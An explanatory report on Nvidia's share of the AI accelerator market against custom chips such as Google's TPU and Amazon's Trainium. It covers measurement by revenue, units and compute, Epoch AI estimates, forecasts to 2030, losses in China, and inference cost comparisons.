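# Nvidia's share of the AI chip market and the rise of custom chips: forecasts to 2030

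## Merchant GPUs, custom chips and how market share is counted

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors designed to multiply large grids of numbers, the main arithmetic in machine learning. Most come from Nvidia, whose chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally developed for computer graphics. Nvidia and its smaller rival AMD sell to any buyer, so the industry calls their chips merchant GPUs. A custom ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), by contrast, is an AI chip that one large buyer designs, or pays a partner to help design, mainly for its own data centers. Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium are by far the most numerous custom chips. Most companies with enough demand to justify designing one are hyperscalers, the few firms, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, that run the largest cloud data centers.

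Published estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market range from about 60% to about 90%. These estimates often measure different things, so a forecast for 2030 is hard to interpret without knowing what it measures.

### Who designs and makes the chips

Nvidia and AMD design their own GPUs and pay Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to fabricate them. Custom chips usually involve a third company. Google designs the TPU's high-level architecture, while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and orders the manufacturing from TSMC. Google then buys the finished TPUs from Broadcom, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the supply of AI hardware. Meta has a similar arrangement with Broadcom for its MTIA chip.

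Amazon keeps more of the work in house. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015, and Annapurna develops Amazon's Trainium chips with some help from Marvell and Alchip. Marvell also works with Microsoft on its Maia chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). OpenAI reached a deal with Broadcom in October 2025 for custom accelerators that would draw a total of 10 gigawatts, with the first due in the second half of 2026. Together, Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95% of the business of co-designing custom chips.

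TSMC makes chips for all of these companies, so custom chips and Nvidia's GPUs compete for the same factory capacity. Tom's Hardware reported that, as of May 2026, Nvidia had secured about 60% of TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Broadcom had about 15% and AMD about 11%.

Buyers use the chips for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers by running large amounts of data through it, and its speed usually depends on how fast the chips do arithmetic. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. The chip must repeatedly fetch the model's numbers from memory, so memory speed often matters more. The consulting firm Deloitte projected that inference would take two-thirds of all AI computing in 2026. Inference is also the natural place to start with a custom chip, because a company that runs the same few models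 billions of times can design the chip for those models. Meta runs inference for Facebook and Instagram on its custom MTIA chips and buys Nvidia GPUs to train its most advanced models.

Custom chips can handle training too. Google trained Gemini 3, then one of the best models in the world, entirely on TPUs, according to *TPUv7*, a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025).

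### Revenue, units and compute

Revenue share is a supplier's percentage of what buyers spend. Unit share is its percentage of the chips, or sometimes servers, shipped. Compute share is its percentage of total computing capacity, which requires putting very different chips on a common scale.

Nvidia's market share can differ a lot depending on whether it is measured by compute, revenue or number of chips. Suppose Nvidia supplies 60 of every 100 units of compute, a 60% share, and charges three times as much per unit as its rivals. Buyers pay Nvidia 60 × 3 = 180 and its rivals 40 × 1 = 40, so Nvidia's revenue share is 180/220, or 82%. If each Nvidia chip also does twice the arithmetic of a rival chip, the 60 units come from 30 Nvidia chips and the other 40 from 40 rival chips. Nvidia's share by number of chips is then 30/70, or 43%.

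If C is Nvidia's compute share and p is the ratio of its price per unit of compute to its rivals' price, its revenue share is

pC / (pC + 1 − C).

At the same threefold price, a 70% share of compute is about an 88% share of revenue. The choice of measure alone could therefore explain most of the gap between 60% and 90%.

The evidence suggests that Nvidia's chips cost about three times as much per unit of compute as custom chips, at least for Google. Epoch AI estimates that Google pays Broadcom about $12,000 for a TPUv7 (Ironwood), while Nvidia's GB200, from the same period, costs $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. The two have similar peak speeds (the TPU is perhaps 8% slower), so the Nvidia chip costs roughly 2.5 to 3.2 times as much per unit of compute. This ratio somewhat overstates the TPU's price advantage, because Google also has design costs that aren't included in what it pays Broadcom.

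The published estimates roughly match this arithmetic. At the low end, Epoch found in January 2026 that Nvidia accounted for over 60% of total AI compute, with Google and Amazon making up most of the rest, according to the summary in *Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months* (2026). At the high end, the Longterm Wiki, an online compilation, gives Nvidia 80–90% of the "AI accelerator market", which would make sense as a share of revenue. Tom's Hardware gives a share of approximately 70% but doesn't specify what it is a share of. This omission is common in the trade press and makes such figures hard to compare with other estimates.

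### Epoch's estimates of compute

The best public source on compute share is Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database that expresses capacity in H100-equivalents. The H100, an Nvidia GPU, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. A million TPUv7s, for example, count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

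Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the world's cumulative total was more than 15 million H100-equivalents when the database launched in January 2026. The database's methodology page now gives about 20 million, over half of them from 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that is TPUs. Epoch presumes that Google owned every TPU it counted through 2025, so TPUs must have made up about 19% of the world total.

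| Designer | Latest estimate | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Over 60% of all AI compute (January 2026) | Nvidia's reported revenue, divided by estimated chip prices |
| Google | About 19% of compute sold since 2022, as derived above | Broadcom's AI revenue, divided by modeled TPU prices |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or about 0.9 million H100-equivalents | Amazon's own disclosure |
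| Huawei | 0.53 million H100-equivalents sold in 2025 | Outside analysts' estimates |
| AMD | Well behind Google | AMD's partial disclosures of GPU revenue, divided by estimated prices |
| Cambricon (China) | About 110,000 chips sold in 2025, or 0.03 million H100-equivalents | Cambricon's annual report |

Google's row is probably already out of date. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, totaling 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about half as much TPU compute in one quarter as in all the years through 2025. Nvidia's sales have also grown, roughly doubling in a year, so its share has not necessarily fallen. Units and compute can also grow at very different rates. In the third quarter, the number of TPUs shipped rose by about 65% from the quarter before, while their compute doubled because Google had moved to more powerful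 chips.

The top of most of Epoch's 90% confidence intervals is about twice the bottom. The Nvidia figures are the most reliable, because Epoch could check them against a public statement. Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million GPUs of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding China. Epoch's model gave 4.3 million for Hopper and 2.5 million for Blackwell.

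The TPU estimate involves more steps. Broadcom reports a single figure for AI chips that combines accelerators and networking products, and its executives have said that accelerators make up 65–70% of it. Epoch estimates how much of that portion comes from Google. It then estimates the production cost of each TPU generation from its parts, adds a Broadcom profit margin of around 60%, and divides Google's spending by the resulting price. An error at any step carries through to the chip count.

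Epoch is least confident in its numbers for Amazon. In early January 2026 it estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It based this on satellite images of two large data centers, Amazon's statements about them, and a rough guess at what fraction of all Trainium2 chips they held. On February 5 Amazon said the number was 1.4 million, which means Epoch's estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure. Epoch has since adopted that figure, but it still leaves out the newer Trainium3 for lack of evidence, and its estimate for Amazon's older chips ranges from 200,000 to 1 million.

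Epoch also leaves out some designers altogether, including Meta and Microsoft. It thinks all the missing chips together make up less than 10% of world compute, in which case Nvidia's true share is slightly lower than the database implies.

A more basic limitation is that H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak speed on paper. Two chips with the same peak speed can differ in memory, software and how much of that speed they reach when running a real model. Epoch AI says the conversion is most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. If inference does account for two-thirds of AI computing, the measure is less accurate for the larger part of the market.

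### Current revenues

Revenue is easier to measure because the main sellers publish it. Nvidia (2026) reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Data center revenue made up $107.6 billion of that, up 110% from a year earlier. Broadcom (2026) reported AI semiconductor revenue of $16.7 billion for the quarter that ended on August 2, up 221%. Broadcom expected $21.7 billion for the following quarter and will publish the result on December 9, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Shares Close at $327.08 Ahead of Dec. 9 Results* (2026).

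Nvidia accounts for 87% of the combined revenue that it and Broadcom last reported. Its share falls to 83% using Broadcom's forecast, which is a fairer comparison because it covers a quarter that ended only a week after Nvidia's. Both percentages are rough because they include networking equipment as well as chips and omit AMD and the Chinese suppliers.

Counts based on chip sellers' revenue also leave out nearly all of Amazon's chips. Amazon develops Trainium for itself and pays its design partners comparatively little, so no seller records a large sale. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that a Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000. An H100 sells for more than $20,000, and the Trainium2 has about two-thirds of its rated speed. Amazon's 1.4 million chips would thus add under $6 billion to a count of spending, while the same amount of compute in H100s would add close to $19 billion even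 at $20,000 each. Any measure in dollars will therefore understate custom chips' share of the computing power in use.

### Where the two categories blur

The companies that design custom chips are also Nvidia's biggest customers. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle provided around half of Nvidia's revenue from its main AI chips in 2023–2025. In the latest quarter, hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center revenue, and other buyers, such as smaller AI clouds and industrial firms, accounted for $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's securities filing. Sales to these other buyers, most of which have no chip of their own, nearly tripled in a year, while sales to hyperscalers grew by roughly 70%.

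Google has begun to act like a merchant chip supplier. In October 2025 it and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed a deal for up to one million TPUs. Patel and colleagues divide the deal into two transactions. Broadcom sells about 400,000 TPUv7s directly to Anthropic, in finished racks worth some $10 billion, and Anthropic places them in data centers that other companies supply. Anthropic rents the remaining 600,000 through Google Cloud, under a contract that Patel and colleagues estimate at $42 billion.

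Anthropic's purchase of 400,000 TPUv7 chips is a hardware sale, at about $25,000 per chip. Its rental of more TPUv7s from Google is cloud revenue, at about $70,000 per chip. The rental price is higher because it also covers the building, the electricity and Google's margin over the life of the contract. Google pays Broadcom only about $12,000 for the bare chip. An analyst adding up the AI chip market could reasonably count a TPUv7 at any of these three prices, or could count the 400,000 that Anthropic owns as merchant chips.

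AI developers normally rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. Renting doesn't complicate spending figures for Nvidia GPUs, because Nvidia has already recorded a sale to the cloud company at the full market price. For a rented TPU, the only recorded hardware sale is Broadcom's, at the lower price Google pays. Epoch has so far used that lower price in its spending figures, but it plans to switch to the average price paid by all TPU customers once outside sales begin to count. Measured spending on TPUs will then rise even if Broadcom's shipments don't increase.

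## Forecasts to 2030 and the record of earlier ones

Forecasts of custom chips' share of the AI chip market in 2027 run from about 13% to almost 60%. Much of the gap arises because the low figure is a share of revenue and the high one is a share of chips shipped. But two firms that both count servers also reach very different answers, so some of the gap is real disagreement. The forecasts of total market size that banks and research firms published in 2024 and 2025 already look far too low, and their forecasts of the split may be no more reliable.

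### How forecasters build their numbers

Some analysts use the packaging capacity a chip designer has booked, and the size of each chip, to estimate the most chips it could ship. The Taiwanese broker Fubon uses roughly this method, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google could build more AI accelerators than Nvidia sells in 2028*. Fubon's supply-chain checks suggest that Google plans to have 12–15 million TPUs in 2028. Fubon expects Nvidia's shipments to rise from 8.2 million GPUs in 2026 to 12.4 million in 2028.

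Fubon's TPU figure is an estimate of Google's demand, which suppliers may not be able to meet. The 2028 TPU will have four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon in one package), so Fubon expects Google's use of factory capacity to more than double from 2027. Fubon doubts that TSMC can supply that much and thinks Google will need Intel as well. Supply depends on more than packaging. DIGITIMES's *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026) lists shortages of high-bandwidth memory, circuit boards and the special glass cloth used in them.

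Other forecasts start from what the buyers plan to spend. The Taiwanese research firm TrendForce expects capital spending by the nine largest cloud companies to exceed $886.7 billion in 2026, up about 90%, and to reach about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026* (2026). Estimating server shipments from spending takes a lot of guesswork. TrendForce expects AI server shipments to grow only about 31% in 2026, a third as fast as the spending, some of which goes to power equipment, cooling and memory. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) combines the two methods, checking factory capacity against capital spending and the growth of AI applications.

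Company guidance is the most direct source of forecasts, since the sellers can see their own orders. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, reported that Nvidia projected 70% revenue growth for its next fiscal year, about $100 billion more than analysts expected. Nvidia raised its projection to about 75% in November, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). In June, Broadcom forecast more than $100 billion of AI chip revenue for fiscal 2027, which starts in November 2026.

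Companies can publish cautious forecasts, however. Morningstar's *Broadcom*, a stock note from mid-2026, treats the $100 billion as conservative and forecasts $125 billion in 2027 and $200 billion in 2028. Broadcom expects to deploy 20 gigawatts of chips for Anthropic and OpenAI over two years, which Morningstar estimates would bring in $200–400 billion in sales. Morningstar was recommending Broadcom's stock as a top pick at the time.

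### The main forecasts

The longest-range forecast that counts servers, TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expands Product Portfolio to Address AI Training and Inference* (2026), puts custom chips in 27.8% of AI servers shipped in 2026 and nearly 40% by 2030. Forecasts in dollars are older. wallstreetcn's *Morgan Stanley's in-depth analysis of the Industry Chain for ASICs* summarizes a December 2024 report in which the bank forecast that custom chips would make up $30 billion of a $238 billion cloud AI chip market in 2027. TechInsights' *Data Center AI Processor Chips and Accelerators*, from early 2025, forecast a $457 billion market in 2030, with $342 billion in GPUs, $104 billion in custom chips and the small remainder in CPUs.

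In the newest forecast, *2027年全球AI伺服器出貨將達465萬台 Google TPU伺服器佔比將破4成 超越NVIDIA* (November 30, 2026), DIGITIMES expects 4.65 million AI servers to ship in 2027, with Google TPU servers making up more than 40% and overtaking Nvidia's.

| Forecaster | Date | Measure | Target year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan Stanley, via wallstreetcn | December 2024 | Revenue | 2027 | Custom chips about 13% ($30 billion of $238 billion) |
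| TechInsights | Early 2025 | Revenue | 2030 | Custom chips about 23% ($104 billion of $457 billion) |
| Counterpoint Research | January 2026 | Chips | 2028 | Custom chips pass 15 million and overtake GPUs |
| TrendForce | March 2026 | AI servers | 2030 | Custom chips nearly 40% |
| Morningstar | Mid-2026 | Compute | None given | Custom chips 25% |
| Fubon, via Tom's Hardware | 2026 | Chips | 2028 | 12–15 million TPUs, 12.4 million Nvidia GPUs |
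| DIGITIMES | October 2026 | High-end chips | 2027 | Custom chips 59%; Nvidia 35%, Google 31% |
| DIGITIMES | November 2026 | AI servers | 2027 | Google over 40%, ahead of Nvidia |

Forecasts of chip volumes have changed quickly. In January 2026 Counterpoint Research expected custom chips to pass 15 million units and overtake GPUs in 2028. By October DIGITIMES expected both to happen in 2027, with custom chips making up 15.3 million of 26 million units. The two firms may define the market differently, but both expect Google to have about 52% of custom chips in 2027.

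Even if the numbers of Nvidia GPUs and Google TPUs were nearly equal, Nvidia would still be far ahead in revenue. DIGITIMES expects 9.1 million Nvidia GPUs and 8 million TPUs in 2027. At Epoch AI's estimated prices for the GB200 ($33,000 to $42,000) and the TPUv7 (about $12,000), Nvidia would receive 76–80% of spending on the two. Prices will be different in 2027, so this is only an illustration.

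Counting servers instead of chips changes the ranking again. DIGITIMES puts Nvidia ahead in chips and Google ahead in servers for the same year, which can both be true because a TPU server holds fewer chips (about four, if the two forecasts are consistent). That doesn't explain why DIGITIMES gives Google alone a larger share of servers in 2027 than TrendForce gives all custom chips in 2030. The firms may define an AI server differently, but if they use the same definition, at least one of them is badly wrong.

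Morningstar's 25% forecast for custom chips is the hardest to interpret. By Epoch AI's count, TPUs already made up about 19% of all compute sold from 2022 through 2025, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips added 4 or 5 percentage points. If Morningstar measures compute the same way, custom chips had almost reached 25% before it published the forecast.

### Testing TrendForce's path to 2030

TrendForce has also published growth rates that can be used to check its 40% figure. In *ASIC Set to Outpace GPU?* (2025), it expected shipments of servers with custom chips to grow by 44.6% in 2026 and those with GPUs by 16.1%. Some web pages wrongly repeat these as average annual rates through 2033, but TrendForce gave them for 2026 alone.

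Suppose the rates did last. If s is the custom share at the start, and custom and GPU servers multiply by a and b each year, then the ratio of custom to GPU servers after n years is

s/(1 − s) × (a/b)ⁿ.

In 2026 the ratio is 27.8/72.2, or 0.385. It would grow by a factor of 1.446/1.161, or about 1.25, each year. After four years it would reach about 0.93, which is a custom share of 48%. (The mistaken reading, carried through to 2033, would give about 64%.)

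For custom servers to reach a 40% share in 2030, their ratio to GPU servers needs to grow by only about 15% a year. If GPU servers kept growing by 16.1% a year, growth in custom servers would have to slow from 44.6% to about 33%. TrendForce's forecast therefore implies that the gap between the two growth rates will narrow considerably.

There are reasons to expect some narrowing. Fast growth is harder to sustain from a larger base, and Nvidia has released products for inference, including a chip based on technology from the startup Groq. Many of Nvidia's newer customers also have no chip of their own to switch to.

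The forecasts for 2027 suggest the opposite, though. DIGITIMES expects shipments of custom chips to rise by 110.9% that year and Nvidia's by 18.2%. Evertiq reported in August that TrendForce itself expects rapid growth in TPU shipments in 2027 and a large increase in Meta's use of its own chips. The growth rates for 2026 are also out of date. Together they imply total server growth of about 23%, but TrendForce has since raised its forecast to nearly 31%.

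On this evidence, the forecast that custom chips will be in 40% of servers by 2030 looks low. The main reason for doubt is that the boom in custom chips expected in 2027 hasn't happened yet, and there may not be enough parts and electricity for it. DIGITIMES warns of a widening shortage of chip substrates and a large backlog of unfinished North American data center projects that lack power.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

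Morgan Stanley made the most testable predictions. Saleem's *Morgan Stanley Research*, an article on the technology site Wccftech, describes a note from early 2025 in which the bank argued that custom chips were no serious threat to Nvidia. The bank put merchant chips at 90% of the market in 2024, with revenue of $98 billion for Nvidia and $5 billion for AMD. For custom chips, it put revenue at $8 billion for Broadcom and about $2 billion for Marvell and Alchip combined. It expected the merchant share to "increase slightly" in 2025.

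Nvidia's share seems to have held steady instead. The growth rates that Nvidia and Broadcom reported this fall imply that Nvidia had about $51 billion of data center revenue in the quarter to October 2025, and that Broadcom had about $5.2 billion of AI chip revenue in the quarter to early August. On those figures, Nvidia had 91% of the two companies' combined revenue, compared with 92% on Morgan Stanley's figures for 2024. The one-point difference means little because the later figures include networking equipment. Morgan Stanley was right that Nvidia would finish 2025 strongly. Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $68.1 billion for the quarter to January 2026, up 20% in three months. Its share of the combined revenue then fell to 87% by the fall of 2026.

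Morgan Stanley's dollar forecast for custom chips was much too low. The bank expected sales to grow from $12 billion in 2024 to $30 billion in 2027, and noted that investors were counting on far more. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for the quarter to August 2026 and its forecast for the next quarter total $38.4 billion. If accelerators make up 65–70% of that, as Broadcom's executives have said, Broadcom alone will have sold $25–27 billion of them in half a year. At the same share, its guidance of over $100 billion for fiscal 2027 would include at least $65 billion of accelerators, more than double the bank's forecast for the whole industry.

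Morgan Stanley also forecast that investment would slow around mid-2026, and considered this Nvidia's greatest long-term risk. Orders had not slowed by then. TrendForce raised its server forecast in August 2026, and Nvidia's revenue rose by 20% between its second and third fiscal quarters. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies rose from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. TrendForce expects growth in capital spending to slow to nearly 50% in 2027, but the amount would still be a record.

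The bank's forecast of the total market was even further off. Its base case for 2027 was $238 billion and its optimistic case was $405 billion. Nvidia's data center revenue is already about $430 billion a year. That figure includes networking equipment and sales to buyers other than cloud companies, but those can't account for most of the error, given how fast Nvidia expects to grow.

Although these two forecasts were bad, the share they imply may turn out to be roughly right. Nvidia's revenue for fiscal 2027 should exceed $400 billion, so growth of 75% would bring fiscal 2028 to more than $700 billion. At the current revenue mix, more than $650 billion of that would come from data centers. If Broadcom made just $100 billion over nearly the same period, it would have about 13% of the combined total, the same as the custom share in Morgan Stanley's base case.

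The true figure will probably be higher. Broadcom's forecast for the quarter to early November already equals 17% of the two companies' combined revenue, and holding sales at that level for a year would bring in $87 billion. Morningstar's $125 billion would make the share about 15%. Including other custom chip suppliers would raise these figures, and including AMD would lower them. Even if the share were 17% or 20%, Morgan Stanley's forecast of it would be off by several percentage points, while its total was too low by a factor of about three.

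The likely explanation is that the same surge in demand raised sales of both kinds of chip. A forecast of market share can be right even when the forecast of market size is wrong, but only if whatever the forecaster missed changed sales of both kinds by about the same proportion. A surprise that affected only one kind, such as Google selling TPUs to outside customers on a large scale, would make the share forecast wrong too.

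Forecasts for 2030 have had the same trouble predicting the market's total size. In August 2025 the research firm Omdia estimated that the market for AI data center chips would be $207 billion that year and $286 billion in 2030. The 2025 figure was reasonable, and TechInsights later estimated $220 billion. But the forecast growth of less than 7% a year was too low. Omdia expected smaller, specialized models and more efficient software to reduce the demand for computing. At its latest pace, Nvidia's data center business takes in $286 billion in about eight months, though this again includes networking.

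Within about a year, TechInsights raised its forecast for the 2030 market from $457 billion to more than $800 billion, and it expected the market to pass $500 billion by 2028 (*Narrative*, 2026). It also raised its forecast for custom chips, citing Google's and Amazon's expansion plans, but its public summary does not give their new share. Part of the increase came from memory, which TechInsights expects to grow faster in custom chips than in GPUs. Custom chips could therefore gain revenue share partly because they contain more expensive memory. The new total may already be too low if Nvidia meets its own guidance.

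### Nvidia's loss of share in China

Government policy drove Nvidia's losses in China more than prices or chip design did. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips, and Beijing pushed government agencies and companies to buy domestic ones. Nvidia claimed 95% of the Chinese market before the sanctions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*.

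In December 2025 the research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 66% in 2024 to 54% in 2025, and predicted 8% for 2026. It expected Huawei to take about half the market and AMD about 12%, according to TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), which doesn't state how share was measured. IDC, another research firm, later counted about 4 million accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. Nvidia had 2.2 million, or 55%, and Chinese companies had 1.65 million, or 41%, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) reported. Bernstein's estimate for 2025 was very close to Nvidia's share of the cards IDC counted.

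No full count for 2026 exists yet, but the evidence so far is consistent with a collapse in Nvidia's sales in China. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecast in April that Chinese vendors would ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators in 2026, up 136%. Bernstein gave Nvidia 8% of the market and companies other than Nvidia and AMD 80%. If the 2.1 million chips made up that 80%, Nvidia's share would be about 200,000 chips, a tenth of IDC's figure for 2025. IDC seems to include less powerful cards, so the real drop could be smaller. Nvidia assumes no sales of data center computing chips to China in its revenue forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027.

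Policy could still change the outlook in either direction. Jensen Huang returned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026 after President Trump intervened on his behalf. Reuters' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia fuels Washington fight over China’s chip access* (2026) reported that his return intensified the dispute over selling chips to China. On December 1, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, repeated the forecast of 75% revenue growth in fiscal 2028 despite new export controls, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang’s Return* (2026).

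Most of what Nvidia lost in China went to other merchant suppliers. Huawei sells its Ascend chips to outside buyers, and Omdia classes them as merchant products. Huawei shipped about 812,000 of the 1.65 million Chinese cards in IDC's count. The chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, whose products are closer to custom chips, together shipped about 381,000. DIGITIMES appears to include Chinese chips in its global total. If it classes Huawei's as ASICs, its 59% forecast for 2027 overstates the share of chips that large buyers design for themselves.

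## Chip prices and the cost of inference

The main argument for custom chips is that Nvidia's are expensive. About three-quarters of Nvidia's revenue is gross profit, so a large buyer can save money with its own chip even after paying a partner to help design it. Tests published since September 2026 suggest that Google's and Amazon's chips now run several AI models more cheaply than Nvidia's Blackwell chips, though Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin, still beat Amazon's chip.

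### Margins and design costs

Gross margin is the percentage of a product's price that remains after subtracting the cost of making it. At a gross margin of 75%, the price is four times the cost. Nvidia's adjusted gross margin was still 75% when it reported results in May 2026, according to *Analysts home in on Nvidia’s inference market share following an earnings win*, a news round-up.

Broadcom charges Google a smaller markup than Nvidia charges its customers. If Broadcom's margin is 60%, as Epoch AI assumes, a $12,000 TPUv7 (Ironwood) costs about $4,800 to make. If Nvidia earns 75% on a GB200 priced at $33,000 to $42,000, the GPU costs roughly $8,000 to $10,500 to make. Nvidia's higher margin would then explain a little over half of the price gap, and the GPU's higher production cost would explain the rest. Nvidia also earns its margin on the processors, switches and cables around the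 GPU. Patel and colleagues estimated that an Ironwood costs Google about 44% less to own and run than a GB200.

The buyer has to weigh these savings against the cost of designing the chip. If a program costs F dollars and saves s dollars on each chip, it breaks even after F/s chips. A $1 billion program that saves $10,000 a chip needs 100,000 chips to break even. At its third-quarter rate of about 800,000 TPUs, Google would pass that number in under two weeks. A company that needed only 20,000 chips would lose $800 million. Each new generation has its own design cost to recover, and the calculation assumes that the chip works and arrives on time.

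The $1 billion figure for developing a custom chip is probably high. Morgan Stanley put the usual budget below that, often far below, according to Saleem. The bank expected Nvidia to spend about $16 billion on research and development in 2025, enough to keep three design teams working in sequence. Nvidia can afford this because it sells so many chips. $16 billion is about $2,000 for each of the 8.2 million GPUs that Fubon expects it to ship in 2026.

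Morgan Stanley also argued that a custom chip's low price is misleading. A custom chip could cost as little as $3,000 when an H100 cost $20,000, but the bank thought custom chips needed more expensive optical links and more programmers' time, and that Nvidia got better prices on memory. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis disagree about the links, at least for Google. They found that Google's network costs less than most competitors' because it needs fewer switches.

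In November 2025, Patel and colleagues described Microsoft's custom chip program, Maia, as struggling, even though Microsoft has plenty of cash and demand. They argued that this left Microsoft renting out Nvidia's hardware at mediocre returns, while Google could earn much better returns on its TPUs.

### Cost per useful operation

Buyers usually compare chips by total cost of ownership (TCO), the hourly cost of owning and running a chip. It includes the chip's share of server, network, building and electricity costs, with the purchase price spread over the hardware's useful life of four or five years.

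A low hourly cost is no help if the chip gets little done. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak arithmetic rate that a model actually uses. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Combining the two measures gives

cost per useful operation = hourly TCO ÷ (peak operations per hour × MFU).

Patel and colleagues used this approach to compare Nvidia's GB300 with an Ironwood TPU rented from Google at $1.60 an hour, and put the TPU's hourly cost about 41% lower. If the TPU's peak rate is also about 8% lower, the two chips cost the same per useful operation when the TPU's MFU is 64% of the GB300's (0.59/0.92). With the GB300 at 30% MFU, the TPU breaks even at 19%. Cost per useful operation is inversely proportional to MFU, so a TPU at 40% would cost about 52% less per useful operation (1 − 19/40) than the GB300 at 30%.

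The three main inputs are estimates and assumptions, not measurements of these chips doing this work. The $1.60 is an estimate of what Anthropic pays under its deal with Google, at the low end of the prices SemiAnalysis had heard. The 30% is a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia GPUs. The 40% is what SemiAnalysis believed Anthropic could achieve with its own expert programmers.

The TPU's cost advantage depends heavily on the assumption that it reaches 40% MFU. If both chips reached 30%, the TPU would be 37% cheaper instead of 52%, and if the TPU reached only 15%, it would be about 27% more expensive. There is some reason to expect a higher MFU on TPUs, because Nvidia and AMD advertise peak rates that their chips can't sustain. Even in tests designed to maximize arithmetic throughput, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of their peak and its Blackwell chips between 70% and 80%. Google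 had less reason to inflate its figures because it long used TPUs mainly for its own work. But MFU also depends heavily on software, which is Nvidia's strength.

The formula works best for training, because inference often depends more on memory speed. Epoch AI has begun comparing inference hardware on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic, as Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, explains. The most direct approach is to run a real model and divide the hourly cost by the number of tokens processed. (Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write.)

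### The September 2026 inference test

SemiAnalysis published the first outside inference results for Ironwood in September 2026. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 Blackwell GPUs. All three ran Qwen3.5 397B, a model with freely available weights, using 8-bit arithmetic. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

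A chip can serve many users slowly or a few users quickly, and serving many is cheaper per token. The test therefore compared costs at the same speed per user. At 100 tokens per second per user, tokens cost 19% less on Ironwood than on the B200 and 34% less than on the B300.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
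| Cost per million tokens at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.41 seconds | 3.75 seconds | 2.40 seconds |
| Hourly cost per chip, derived from the test's other figures | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |

Ironwood did best at the slow, high-volume setting of 20 tokens per second per user, where it processed 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300. But users waited more than twice as long for the first token as they did on the B300. Ironwood's lead was much smaller at a median response time of 20 seconds, and at around 30 seconds the B200 was slightly cheaper.

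Most of Ironwood's advantage comes from its hourly cost. Even at its best setting, it processed only about 5% more tokens than the Nvidia chips. At 100 tokens per second per user, it processed about 14% fewer than the B200 and 18% fewer than the B300, based on the hourly costs in the table. Those costs come from a financial model that SemiAnalysis sells, and they assume that an AI company buys its TPUs. SemiAnalysis thinks Anthropic rents them for $1.60 an hour. At that price, a million tokens would cost about $0.24, more than on a B200 that the user owns. Google's own cost is only $1.03 an hour, so its advantage is larger than an outside buyer's.

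Nvidia was ahead of Google's Ironwood in two cases that matter in practice. The first is 4-bit arithmetic, which lets a chip do more operations per second at some loss of quality. Blackwell GPUs support it directly and Ironwood doesn't. The second is disaggregated serving, in which one group of chips reads the prompt and another generates the answer, so engineers can tune each group for its job. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs that supports this method, delivered about 30% more performance per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times, though the two were close at short and long ones. Google uses disaggregated serving internally but had not finished a version for customers.

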